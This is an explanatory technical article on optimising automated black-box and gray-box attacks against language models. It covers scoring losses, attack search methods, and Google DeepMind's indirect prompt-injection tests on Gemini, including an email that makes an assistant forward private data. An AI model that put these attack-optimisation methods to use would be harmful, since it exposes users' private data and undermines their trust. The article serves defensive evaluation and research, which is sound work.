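# Black-box and gray-box attacks on language models, and the loss functions each permits

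## What the attacker sees and what can be computed from it

In a black-box attack on a language model, the attacker can send the model text and read its replies but cannot look inside it. A gray-box attacker sees a little more, usually the probabilities behind the replies. Most commercial models run behind an interface that hides their weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), so an outside attacker normally has one of these two kinds of access. Much of the work is automated, with a program that writes candidate texts, tries them on the model, scores each one and keeps the better ones. The search depends on how candidates are scored, and the attacker can use only scores that can be computed from what they observe.

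### From next tokens to attacks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce a reply, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The reply is a sampled output, and the same prompt may produce a different reply next time. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $c$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues set out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026):

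$$p(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a reply gets longer. A reply of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 4%. Researchers therefore add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 have natural logarithms that sum to −1.38, and $e^{-1.38}$ gives their product, 0.25. The cross-entropy of the string is the same sum with its sign reversed, 1.38. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to convert a cross-entropy into the probability that a model produces one exact text.

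Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections come up throughout this field. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input to get around the model's safety training, for instance to obtain instructions that the model would normally refuse to give. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent, and the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who regularly asks an assistant to summarise unread emails. The attacker sends that user an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant retrieves it with the rest, and if the instructions work, it calls a function that forwards the private emails to the attacker.

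The trigger is the text that the attacker controls and optimises, and the target model is the model under attack. A judge scores each output as a success (1) or a failure (0). For the email attack, the judge can be a short program that checks whether the output contains the right function call, correctly formatted and with the private data in it. For a jailbreak, the judge is usually another language model that grades the reply, which is more error-prone. The attacker often also picks a target string, the exact output that the trigger should cause.

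### Three levels of access and their disputed names

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which describe how a small change to each part of the input would change a score. An attacker with black-box access sees only sampled outputs. Gray-box access, as Shi and colleagues define it, adds output probabilities or some way to approximate them. They consider this realistic because an attacker can often approximate a model's loss even when the interface does not show it.

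Definitions of these categories vary. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) draws the same lines: white-box methods use gradients, grey-box methods use output logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), and black-box methods use only final predictions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines grey-box access more broadly, as any limited view of a system's inner workings. This access comes in many degrees and may include neuron activations as well as sampling probabilities. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) don't use the term "gray-box". They have two black-box settings, "with logits" and "generation only", although several of them also worked on the Gemini paper that calls the first gray-box.

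NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also counts access to confidence scores as black-box access in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It separates score-based attacks, which use those scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. It uses "gray-box" for attackers with partial background knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term the same way. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), the gray-box attacker knows how the developer fine-tuned the model and has a set of similar data, but still sees only sampled outputs.

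*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition of "gray-box" furthest from the rest. Its gray-box attacker lacks the parameters but can observe the model's responses, which is black-box access by almost any other definition. The paper's introduction adds to the confusion by linking white-box and gray-box methods to gradients and logits. A "gray-box" result in one paper can therefore rest on less information than a "black-box" result in another, so anyone comparing attack success rates across papers has to check what each query returned.

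### From the ideal objective to a loss

Consider the attacker in the email example. The trigger has to work on users whose requests the attacker has not read and on private data the attacker has not seen. Write $x$ for the trigger, $u$ for the user's request and $d$ for the private data. The output of the target model is $M(u, d, x)$, and $J$ is the judge. In Google DeepMind's threat model, which is the source of this formulation, the ideal trigger is the one with the highest expected success:

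$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{u,\,d}\big[\,J(M(u, d, x),\, d)\,\big]$$

The expectation is over all the requests and private data that might appear alongside the trigger. The attacker cannot compute it, because they do not know how either is distributed and secrets come in too many formats to list. Instead, the attacker makes up $N$ training examples, each with a realistic but fictional conversation and private data, and optimises the average over them. How well this average approximates the expectation depends on how closely the examples resemble real data, so the final measurement uses examples that were not used in the optimisation.

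An attacker who sees only outputs can run the trigger on each example, pass the output $y_i$ to the judge and count the failures. This is the 0-1 loss:

$$L_{0\text{-}1}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[J(y_i, d_i) = 0\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A loss of 0.7 means the attack failed on 70% of the examples. This is very nearly the quantity the attacker cares about, and the attacker can compute it from the replies alone. But it is coarse. With 50 examples and one sample of each, it changes in steps of two percentage points, and a trigger that almost worked gets the same loss as one that had no effect. Because the outputs are sampled, running the same trigger again can give a different loss.

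If the attacker can read or estimate $p_i$, the probability that the output on example $i$ is a success, a second loss becomes available. This is the cross-entropy loss, or negative log-likelihood:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

This loss is zero when success is certain on every example, and it grows without limit as any single $p_i$ approaches zero. Unlike the count of failures, it changes when $p_i$ rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, although both triggers would almost always fail in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, to predict failures that appear only after a model's release. They point out that a single output shows only whether the behaviour occurred, while the probability that a query elicits it is continuous, and that jailbreaks that seem useless often have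 a small probability above zero.

### Loss values without gradients

White-box attacks use both cross-entropy and its gradients. With gray-box access, the attacker can compute the cross-entropy but not the gradients. A query returns the values needed to compute the loss of one candidate trigger, without indicating which change to the trigger would lower it. The attacker therefore has to propose a change, query again and compare the losses.

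Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used white-box attack, uses the gradient to pick out promising token substitutions, then tests a batch of them on the model and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues report that this testing takes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to optimise a text of only 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are a million possible single-token changes, and one gradient computation gives a rough ranking of them all. A gray-box attacker has no gradient and must find good candidates some other way, for example by making random edits or asking another language model for suggestions.

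NIST describes a partial substitute, zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient from scores alone by observing how they respond to changes in the input. It suits images, where a pixel can become very slightly brighter. Text can't change in such small steps, because one token has to replace another, and changing one word can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. Casper and colleagues accordingly say that gray-box access allows attacks guided by sampling probabilities, but not gradient-based attacks. Gray-box attackers can compare candidates better, so they waste less of the search.

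### One target string and all the other successes

The $p_i$ in the cross-entropy formula is the probability of success, which no interface reports directly. An interface may report the probabilities of particular tokens, from which an attacker can compute the probability of one specific string, but this is not the same as the probability of success.

Let $A$ be the set of all complete outputs that the judge would accept. The probability of success is the sum of their probabilities, as Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write it, and the target string $y^{*}$ is only one member of the set:

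$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{y \in A} p(y \mid u, d, x) \;\geq\; p(y^{*} \mid u, d, x)$$

The probability of one successful string is thus a lower bound on the probability of success. Suppose the model produces the bare function call with probability 0.02, the same call after a line of greeting with probability 0.03, and the same call after a summary of the user's emails with probability 0.05. All three outputs forward the data, so the attack succeeds at least 10% of the time, but using the bare call as the target string accounts for only 2%. The sum over $A$ usually has too many terms to compute, so attackers use the bound.

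A bound can rank triggers in the wrong order. One trigger may raise the probability of the bare call to 0.03 and do nothing for the variants, while another lowers it to 0.01 and makes the variants common. A search that optimizes the probability of the target string will keep the first. Jones and colleagues weigh accuracy against compute in their own measurements. Computing the probability of a specific output takes only one pass through the model, but that probability may not reflect the real chance of a useful answer. Repeated sampling comes closer to measuring that chance but takes much more compute.

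The inequality also requires that the target count as a success whatever follows it. A finished function call meets this condition if the judge only checks whether the output contains the call. Jailbreak attacks usually target an agreeable opening phrase instead, in the hope that a harmful answer will follow. The probability of an opening phrase is a sum over all its continuations, including failures, so it is not a lower bound on the probability of success. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which GCG found a trigger that made Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google, start with the target phrase more than 60% of the time, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly.

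That case was not unusual. Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on four open models, with the usual opening phrase as the target, and labelled the replies by hand. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed. Attacks that reached a lower loss drew fewer outright refusals but more incomplete or off-target answers, and their failure rate stayed above 80%. When the researchers skipped the search and wrote the opening phrase into the model's reply themselves, which makes the loss zero, many of the completions still failed. A model can therefore look robust to defenders only because the attacker optimised the wrong objective.

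What would a good target be? Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, give a precise answer in terms of gradients. Let $\psi(y)$ be a harmfulness score for the output, such as the judge's 0 or 1. Differentiating the logarithm of the expected score with respect to the trigger gives

$$\nabla_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\psi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\psi(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p}[\psi(y')]}$$

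When target strings are drawn from the distribution $\pi$, raising their probability changes the trigger in the same direction as raising the expected score directly. With a 0-or-1 judge, $\pi$ is the model's own output distribution restricted to successful outputs, so the right targets are the successes that this particular model is already most likely to produce. Because $\pi$ depends on the current trigger, the targets should change as the trigger does. Early in a search, almost no outputs succeed, so the attacker has no samples from $\pi$ to use as targets. Xu and colleagues address this by building artificial targets from the model's own replies, a step for which their method needs token probabilities.

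### When successes are rare

The same shortage of early successes is the main weakness of the 0-1 loss. Suppose that, on a single training example, one trigger succeeds with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.004. The second is four times as likely to succeed, and a search that could detect this difference would keep it and build on it.

A black-box attacker draws 100 samples with each trigger. The chance that none of the 200 outputs is a success is $0.999^{100} \times 0.996^{100}$, or about 61%. When that happens, both triggers have a measured loss of exactly 1, and the attacker learns nothing about which to keep. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) states the general rule that when the true probability is far below $1/n$, the average of $n$ samples is almost always zero and cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. Dorman and colleagues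 start from the same observation in their work on rare outputs.

More samples help, slowly. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed to detect this difference with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting it) in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.001 \times 0.999 + 0.004 \times 0.996\,\big]}{(0.004 - 0.001)^2} \approx 4{,}300$$

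That is 4,300 samples with each trigger, of which about 4 would succeed with the worse trigger and 17 with the better one. At that precision, a search with as many evaluations as GCG (500 steps of 512) would need about 1.1 billion queries. No sensible attacker would search this way, and one who needs only a rough ranking can accept a weaker test. But the high query count is why black-box attackers look for other signals while successes are still rare.

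If the attacker can read the exact probability of success, one reading per trigger gives a cross-entropy of 6.91 for the first and 5.52 for the second. The gap of $\ln 4 = 1.39$ has no sampling noise and would be the same if both probabilities were a thousand times smaller. In practice, the attacker reads the probability of a target string, which is subject to the reservations above, so real gray-box access falls short of this ideal.

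The advantage of seeing probabilities also shrinks as the attack improves, so it is largest for an attacker who has not yet had any success. Telling a 20% success rate from a 40% one takes only about 80 samples of each, at the same statistical power and significance level.

### When the two losses disagree

On a single training example the two losses always rank triggers in the same order, if the probabilities are exact, because the logarithm rises whenever the probability does. With several examples they can part ways. Take two training examples and two triggers:

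| | Success on example 1 | Success on example 2 | Average success | Expected 0-1 loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven trigger | 0.90 | 0.05 | 47.5% | 0.525 | 1.55 |
| Even trigger | 0.30 | 0.30 | 30% | 0.70 | 1.20 |

The uneven trigger has the higher attack success rate, but the even trigger has the lower cross-entropy. An attacker who minimised cross-entropy would therefore choose the less successful trigger, even if they knew every probability exactly.

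The two losses rank the triggers differently because they average differently. The 0-1 loss depends on the ordinary mean of the success probabilities. Cross-entropy averages their logarithms, which ranks triggers by the geometric mean, here $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.21$ for the uneven trigger and 0.30 for the even one. A single low value greatly reduces a geometric mean. *RL2ML* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, where the same choice arises, describes this as a difference in weights, since the slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$ and the slope of $p$ is 1 everywhere. For the uneven trigger, cross-entropy therefore weights a small gain on the second example by 20 and one on the first by 1.1. Raising 0.05 to 0.10 and raising 0.90 to 0.95 each add 2.5 percentage points to average success, but the first lowers the cross-entropy by 0.35 and the second by 0.03.

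Whether this is a fault depends on what the attacker wants. For a universal trigger, one meant to work across many conversations, there is some sense in a score that refuses to write off the hard cases. The preference also looks better if the attacker can try more than once. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands the logarithm as a series,

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

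in which $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail. Average success in one attempt corresponds to the first term alone, while the logarithm also takes in the chances of succeeding within two attempts, three attempts and so on, with decreasing weight. In the example, the uneven trigger is still ahead with two attempts at each conversation, at 54% against 51%. With three, the even trigger overtakes it, 66% to 57%.

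## Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini under both kinds of access

The email attack described above comes from Google DeepMind's tests of its own Gemini models, which Shi and colleagues published in May 2025. The black-box and gray-box attackers had the same task and the same target model, so the results at first seem to compare the two kinds of access directly.

*Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025), Google's technical report on the next generation of models, describes a version of the test in which the private data, such as a passport number, is in the user's conversation with the assistant and not in other emails. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls its email-sending function to send the number to the attacker's address, and fails if Gemini only summarises the attacker's email.

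The trigger has to make the model find the number in the history and copy it correctly, whatever the conversation. Comanici and colleagues consider this harder than provoking a generic bad reply. It also demands some skill from the target model, so a model can resist the attack simply because it is too weak to find and copy the number.

Shi and colleagues gave log-probabilities to some of their simulated attackers because outsiders can sometimes approximate them, for instance from the loss that a fine-tuning service reports. A company testing its own product also has a reason to give attackers this access, because a low attack success rate is reassuring only if the attack was strong. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, a public description of the same framework, points out that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

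### Three attacks and the signal each one uses

In its announcement of the report, Google DeepMind (2025) said that searching for vulnerabilities manually is slow and inefficient, especially as models change quickly. The three main attacks therefore automate the search. Actor-Critic and Beam Search use log-probabilities, while Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only sampled outputs.

The Actor-Critic attack is named after a reinforcement learning method in which one component proposes actions and another evaluates them. Attackers use a language model they control to write a trigger, then run the trigger on Gemini and get a score based on the probability of the desired function call. Their model uses that score to revise the trigger. These steps repeat until the trigger works across conversations. The triggers are ordinary prose and become more persuasive with each round.

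Beam Search builds its trigger by adding random tokens to a request, so it doesn't need a language model to write one. It starts with a blunt request to email the private data to the attacker. If Gemini doesn't comply, the attack adds random tokens to the end of the request and measures the probability of success again. It keeps the tokens if the probability rose, removes them otherwise, and then tries others. The finished trigger is a plain request followed by what looks like gibberish.

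A search like this depends on detecting very small improvements. Suppose some random tokens raise the probability of the function call from 0.0010 to 0.0011. The log-probability rises by 0.095, which the attacker can see immediately. An attacker who could only count successes would need about 1.6 million samples with each version to detect the same change, by the formula in the previous section.

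TAP gets by without probabilities. Mehrotra and colleagues designed it to produce jailbreaks, and Google adapted it to this scenario. An attacker's model writes several variations on a trigger, then variations on the better ones, so the attempts branch out like a tree. The attack prunes the weak branches and continues from the rest. Comanici and colleagues describe its triggers as more creative than those of the other two attacks, with devices such as role-playing. (Shi and colleagues also ran a simpler attack based on random variation.)

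### Edit distance as a black-box loss

To prune the tree, TAP has to rank triggers that have all failed so far. A 0-1 loss can't rank them, because it gives every failure the same value. The original version of TAP uses a judge model to grade each reply from 1 to 10, which should identify the failures that came close.

The graded judge did not help in the email scenario because of placeholders. A model can correctly call the send function with the attacker's address but write a placeholder such as "passport number" instead of the actual number. A judge that grades by meaning rates this as near-complete success. A search that follows the grades can then settle on triggers that reliably produce well-formed emails containing no private information.

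Shi and colleagues replaced the grade with edit distance to the target string. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The attacker invented the private data in the training examples, so they know exactly what the function call should look like in each one. If $y_i$ is the output on example $i$ and $y_i^{*}$ is the target string for that example, a loss of this kind is

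$$L_{\text{edit}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{ED}(y_i,\, y_i^{*})$$

where $\operatorname{ED}$ is the edit distance. Take a target string of 70 characters that contains a nine-character passport number:

| Output of the target model | 0-1 loss | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| The exact function call | 0 | 0 |
| The call with one wrong digit | 1 | 1 |
| The call with an eight-letter placeholder for the number | 1 | 9 |
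| A 300-character summary of the email | 1 | at least 230 |

The 0-1 loss treats the last three outputs alike, while edit distance puts them in a sensible order. An attacker can compute edit distance from the text of the replies alone, so it is a black-box loss. The calculation takes only a short program, so the attacker does not have to pay for another model to grade each reply.

Edit distance is still a proxy loss, and it can mislead. Suppose one trigger always produces the call with the placeholder, while another works half the time and otherwise produces the 300-character summary. The first has an average edit distance of 9 and never succeeds. The second has an average of at least 115 and succeeds on half the examples. An attacker who minimised the average would keep the first trigger, as they might have done with the graded judge. The advantage of edit distance is that a placeholder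 scores worse than a success, so a search that has reached the placeholder can still reduce the loss.

Edit distance also penalizes long outputs if the comparison covers the whole reply. A successful call after 200 characters of polite introduction has a distance of 200, while a 40-character refusal has a distance of at most 70. Among refusals, edit distance mostly measures wording and length, which have little to do with how close the model was to complying. The loss is therefore most useful once the model has started to produce something like the right call.

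It also requires a single correct answer that the attacker knows in advance. An attacker who wants the target model to break a content policy has no such answer, because many different replies would break it. In the same technical report, Comanici and colleagues describe separate tests for policy violations, in which black-box attackers use scores from judge models as their reward. Google's preference for edit distance in the email scenario applies only to attacks with an exact target.

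### The results on undefended Gemini 2.0

Shi and colleagues compared the attacks on Gemini 2.0 in 12 settings without added defences. TAP had the highest attack success rate in 10 of them. In one setting the results were as follows:

| Attack | Signal | Attack success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Outputs only | 99.8% | 2,700 |
| Actor-Critic | Log-probabilities | 66.2% | 540 |
| Beam Search | Log-probabilities | 74.8% | 12,519 |

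TAP, the attack with the least information, succeeded most often and used less than a quarter of the queries that Beam Search needed. Actor-Critic used the fewest queries, a fifth as many as TAP, and still succeeded about two times in three.

An attacker who can see the probabilities can usually see the outputs as well, so a gray-box attacker could run TAP unchanged and ignore the extra information. The best gray-box attack must therefore be at least as good as the best black-box attack. The results show only that two particular ways of using log-probabilities did worse than one particular way of using text, not that black-box access is better for an attacker.

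The attacks differ in much more than their loss. Beam Search adds random tokens to a fixed request, while TAP writes whole scenarios and pursues several at once. If attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeed through role-playing, Beam Search has almost no chance of finding that approach, however good its score. Actor-Critic is closer to TAP because it also writes natural language, but it refines its triggers without the same branching and pruning. It also used fewer queries, so these figures don't show how well it would have done with 2,700.

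A reply can also be more informative than a probability, because a refusal sometimes includes what looked suspicious in the instruction. An attacker's model can then remove that part in the next version. To isolate the value of log-probabilities, one would have to run the same search twice with the same number of queries, once with edit distance as the loss and once with the log-probability.

### Four faults in the log-probability score

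Another reason to be careful with the comparison is that the score guiding the two gray-box attacks was poor, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. They fault it for poor calibration, averaging over tokens, sensitivity to length, and fragility when the output varies in harmless ways. They also found that the probability was only weakly related to actual success.

A score is well calibrated if its values match real success rates, so that triggers with a score equivalent to 20% work about one time in five. A language model draws its replies from the same probabilities that the attacker reads, so the score should match the rate at which the model produces one exact string, provided the software samples from the unmodified distribution. The judge accepts many other strings too, so this doesn't guarantee that the score matches the attack's success rate.

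The averaging fault comes from dividing the log-probability of the target string by its number of tokens, $T$:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\big(y^{*}_t \mid c,\, y^{*}_1, \dots, y^{*}_{t-1}\big)$$

Consider a function call of 20 tokens. The model almost never starts its reply with the first token of the call, which has a probability of $10^{-6}$. Once that token is in place, the rest of the call follows almost automatically, and each remaining token has a probability of 0.99. The average is

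$$s = \frac{\ln 10^{-6} + 19 \ln 0.99}{20} = \frac{-13.82 - 0.19}{20} \approx -0.70$$

The average of −0.70 hides the one token that prevents the attack from working, because the other 19 are already likely. A string of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has almost the same average, and the model would produce it a quarter of the time. The probability of the 20-token call is about $8 \times 10^{-7}$, some 300,000 times lower.

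Averaging does not change the ranking of triggers when the attacker compares them on one fixed target string, because every score is divided by the same number of tokens, here 20. If a new trigger raises the probability of the first token from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, both the sum and the average go up. Averaging causes trouble when targets have different lengths, because it gives each token in a short target more weight than each token in a long one. Lengths can differ even within one attack, since private data in different conversations may take up different numbers of tokens.

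Without averaging, longer targets look harder to elicit, because every additional token lowers the total probability. A call of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of 36%, and a call of 40 such tokens has 13%. The longer call may only contain a longer email address or a subject line. An attacker comparing the two totals would conclude that the shorter call was almost three times as easy to elicit, even though every token in both calls had the same probability.

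An attacker who wants to know whether a trigger makes the malicious call more likely than the innocent summary might subtract one score from the other, but this can make the problem worse. Suppose the summary has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. Its average log-probability is −0.69, about the same as that of the call above, so the two look about equally likely when scores are averaged. The totals are −14.0 for the call and −69.3 for the summary, which makes the call look far more likely. Both comparisons are wrong because the model will almost always write some summary, but this exact wording is only one of an enormous number of possible summaries.

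The last fault, fragility to harmless variation, comes from relying on a single target string. A model can write the same function call with single or double quotation marks, or with the arguments in another order. The judge accepts all of these versions, but only the one that matches the target string gets a good score.

An attacker with gray-box access could avoid these faults, for example by adding up the probabilities of several equivalent calls or by using the total log-probability when comparing triggers on one target. The low success rates of Actor-Critic and Beam Search on Gemini 2.0 therefore reflect the chosen score as well as the search methods, and a defender who wants a worst-case estimate should not treat them as the limit of what an attacker can achieve with log-probabilities.

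### Attacks on defended models

Shi and colleagues also measured how much the attacks gain from adapting to a defence. In a non-adaptive test, the evaluator tries the defended model with triggers that an attack found without the defence. In an adaptive test, the attack runs again with the defence in place, so it can use the loss to find triggers that get past the defence. The report also includes a static test of 1,799 prompts, which don't change in response to a new defence.

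Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker had access to the defended model, equalled or beat attacks made without seeing the defence in only 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight, they produced weaker triggers. An adaptive attacker should never do worse, because they could include the non-adaptive trigger among their candidates and keep it if they found nothing better.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to a noisy objective, and a simple calculation shows that their explanation is plausible. Suppose the old trigger succeeds 40% of the time against the defence and a new candidate succeeds 30% of the time. If the attacker tries each on 50 examples and keeps the one with more successes, they will keep the worse trigger about one time in eight. A search makes many such choices, and each wrongly chosen trigger becomes the starting point for further changes. Log-probabilities have much less sampling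 noise, but they are only weakly related to success, so they can also make the search choose worse triggers.

Anyone who tests defences should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate. Counting only the adaptive attack would have made the defence look stronger than it was in those eight cases. Testers should also avoid reading too much into small differences between attacks, since a second run of the same search might end with a different trigger.

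### Gemini 2.5 after adversarial training

For Gemini 2.5, Google added adversarial training against indirect prompt injections. In this kind of training, developers generate attacks and then fine-tune the model to ignore the hidden instructions and carry on with what the user asked for. Comanici and colleagues ran the same three attacks on several generations of Gemini, with passport numbers as the private data. They report the success rate of the best trigger on 500 held-out scenarios. The figures for Gemini 1.5 below follow from the changes they give for the newer models:

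| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 96.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Beam Search's success rate fell the most between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, from 67.2% to 4.2%. TAP's fell from 98.4% to 53.6%, and Actor-Critic's from 68.0% to 40.8%. One possible reason is that Beam Search always starts with an undisguised request, which a model can easily learn to ignore in training. If the function call then becomes so unlikely that no random tokens noticeably raise its probability, the search can't make progress. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same attack succeeded 63.8% of the time on 2.5 Pro.

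Comanici and colleagues credit the adversarial training with the improvement. That is the obvious explanation, but the new generation of models also differs from the last in many other ways, and the table can't separate their effects. They also conclude that 2.5 Pro is less resilient than 2.5 Flash because greater capability makes the defences less effective. Pro was less resilient to Actor-Critic and Beam Search, but TAP did considerably worse on Pro than on Flash. A lack of capability can also make a model look safer than it is. Comanici and colleagues think Actor-Critic and TAP did worse on 2.0 Flash-Lite than on 2.0 Flash because the smaller model was less capable, not because it was better protected.

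The table also shows that the best attack depended on the model. TAP, which uses only the model's outputs, was best on 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, while an attack that used log-probabilities was best on the other four models. On 2.5 Pro, both gray-box attacks succeeded about twice as often as TAP. Testing only 2.0 Flash or only 2.5 Pro would therefore have given a misleading impression of how much log-probabilities help an attacker.

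A real attacker will use whichever attack works, so the highest success rate in each column matters most to a defender. That rate fell from 98.4% on 2.0 Flash to 53.6% on 2.5 Flash, a much smaller improvement than for Beam Search alone. It fell from 99.4% on 1.5 Pro to 63.8% on 2.5 Pro.

### What Google and others have published since

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages are weak evidence about the assistants that Google runs today. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), writing for the Google team that secures its generative AI products, says that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem that can be solved once, because models, their automated uses and the content they read keep changing. In October 2026 Google published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a much newer model.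 Its section on adversarial robustness covers jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm, where the user is the attacker.

Outside researchers have tested Gemini 3 Pro, which falls between those generations. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, a 2026 paper on a red-teaming platform for AI agents, reports that indirect attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 40.4% on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 35.9% on GPT-5.4. The attacker, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had optimised its attacks on GPT-5.1, not Gemini, yet they worked better on Gemini than on the two newer GPT models. This shows that an attacker may not need any feedback from the target model, let alone its log-probabilities, if a substitute is similar enough. The tasks differ from Google's email scenario, so the 60.0% does not show whether Gemini has become more or less robust since version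 2.5.

TAP's strong results on Gemini 2.0 have not carried over to every newer model either. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which introduces a competing attack called PIMiner, TAP succeeded in 8% of cases on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. PAIR, a simpler attack that refines one prompt at a time, succeeded in 1%. PIMiner and attackers trained by reinforcement learning did considerably better, but the paper reports their success rates over ten attempts, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

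## Attackers that learn from success or failure alone

Log-probabilities and edit distance both give an attacker a graded score even for triggers that fail. Without them, the attacker has only the judge's verdict of success or failure on each output. The simplest way to use that verdict is to vary a trigger at random until a version succeeds.

### Random variation until something succeeds

For jailbreaks, this method is called Best-of-N. The attacker makes random surface changes to a request that the model refuses, such as capitalising random letters, and keeps trying new versions until one succeeds, since a single harmful reply is enough. If each version succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.01$, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

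In the email attack, the trigger has to work on conversations the attacker has not seen, so Shi and colleagues tested each random variation on many prompts. They started with a blunt instruction to email the user's passport number, which worked on 8% of 1,000 training prompts against Gemini 2.0. Over 100 steps, they randomly deleted vowels and switched letters between upper and lower case, keeping the version with the highest success rate. This raised the success rate to 44% on the training prompts, and from 4% to 32% on 500 separate validation prompts. Shuffling the words made the attack much worse because the model could no longer follow the instruction.

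None of these changes made the instruction more persuasive, so the model's resistance must have depended partly on spelling and capitalisation. But the search started with an instruction that already worked 8% of the time. At that rate, a test on 1,000 prompts yields about 80 successes, enough to recognise a better version. If the first instruction had worked once in 100,000 attempts, it and most of its variations would have scored zero.

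The method also wastes queries. If each step tested one new version on all 1,000 training prompts, the search made about 100,000 queries, whereas TAP reached 99.8% on a similar task with 2,700. The search makes random changes without using information about why earlier versions failed. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), OpenAI's paper on an automated attacker, compared independent attempts with attempts that could build on earlier results. For the same number of queries, attempts that could build on earlier results succeeded more often, and their lead grew as the number of queries increased. However, that attacker could see more than success or failure, including the target model's replies and sometimes token probabilities.

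### A gradient from yes-or-no results

An attacker can also learn from earlier attempts by using reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the triggers. Each trigger receives a reward of 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and training adjusts the model's parameters to increase future reward.

The 0-1 loss has no useful slope in the text of a trigger, but the attacker model's probability of writing each trigger does change smoothly with its parameters. Suppose it can write only two triggers, one that succeeds 10% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time, and that it writes the better one with probability $q$. Its expected success is

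$$0.1(1-q) + 0.4q = 0.1 + 0.3q$$

The slope is 0.3, so the attacker should raise $q$. Neither trigger has changed, only how often the model writes each one.

In general, let $\pi_\phi(x)$ be the probability that an attacker model with parameters $\phi$ writes trigger $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the reward. The gradient of expected success, known as the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\big[r(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\big[\,r(x)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x)\,\big]$$

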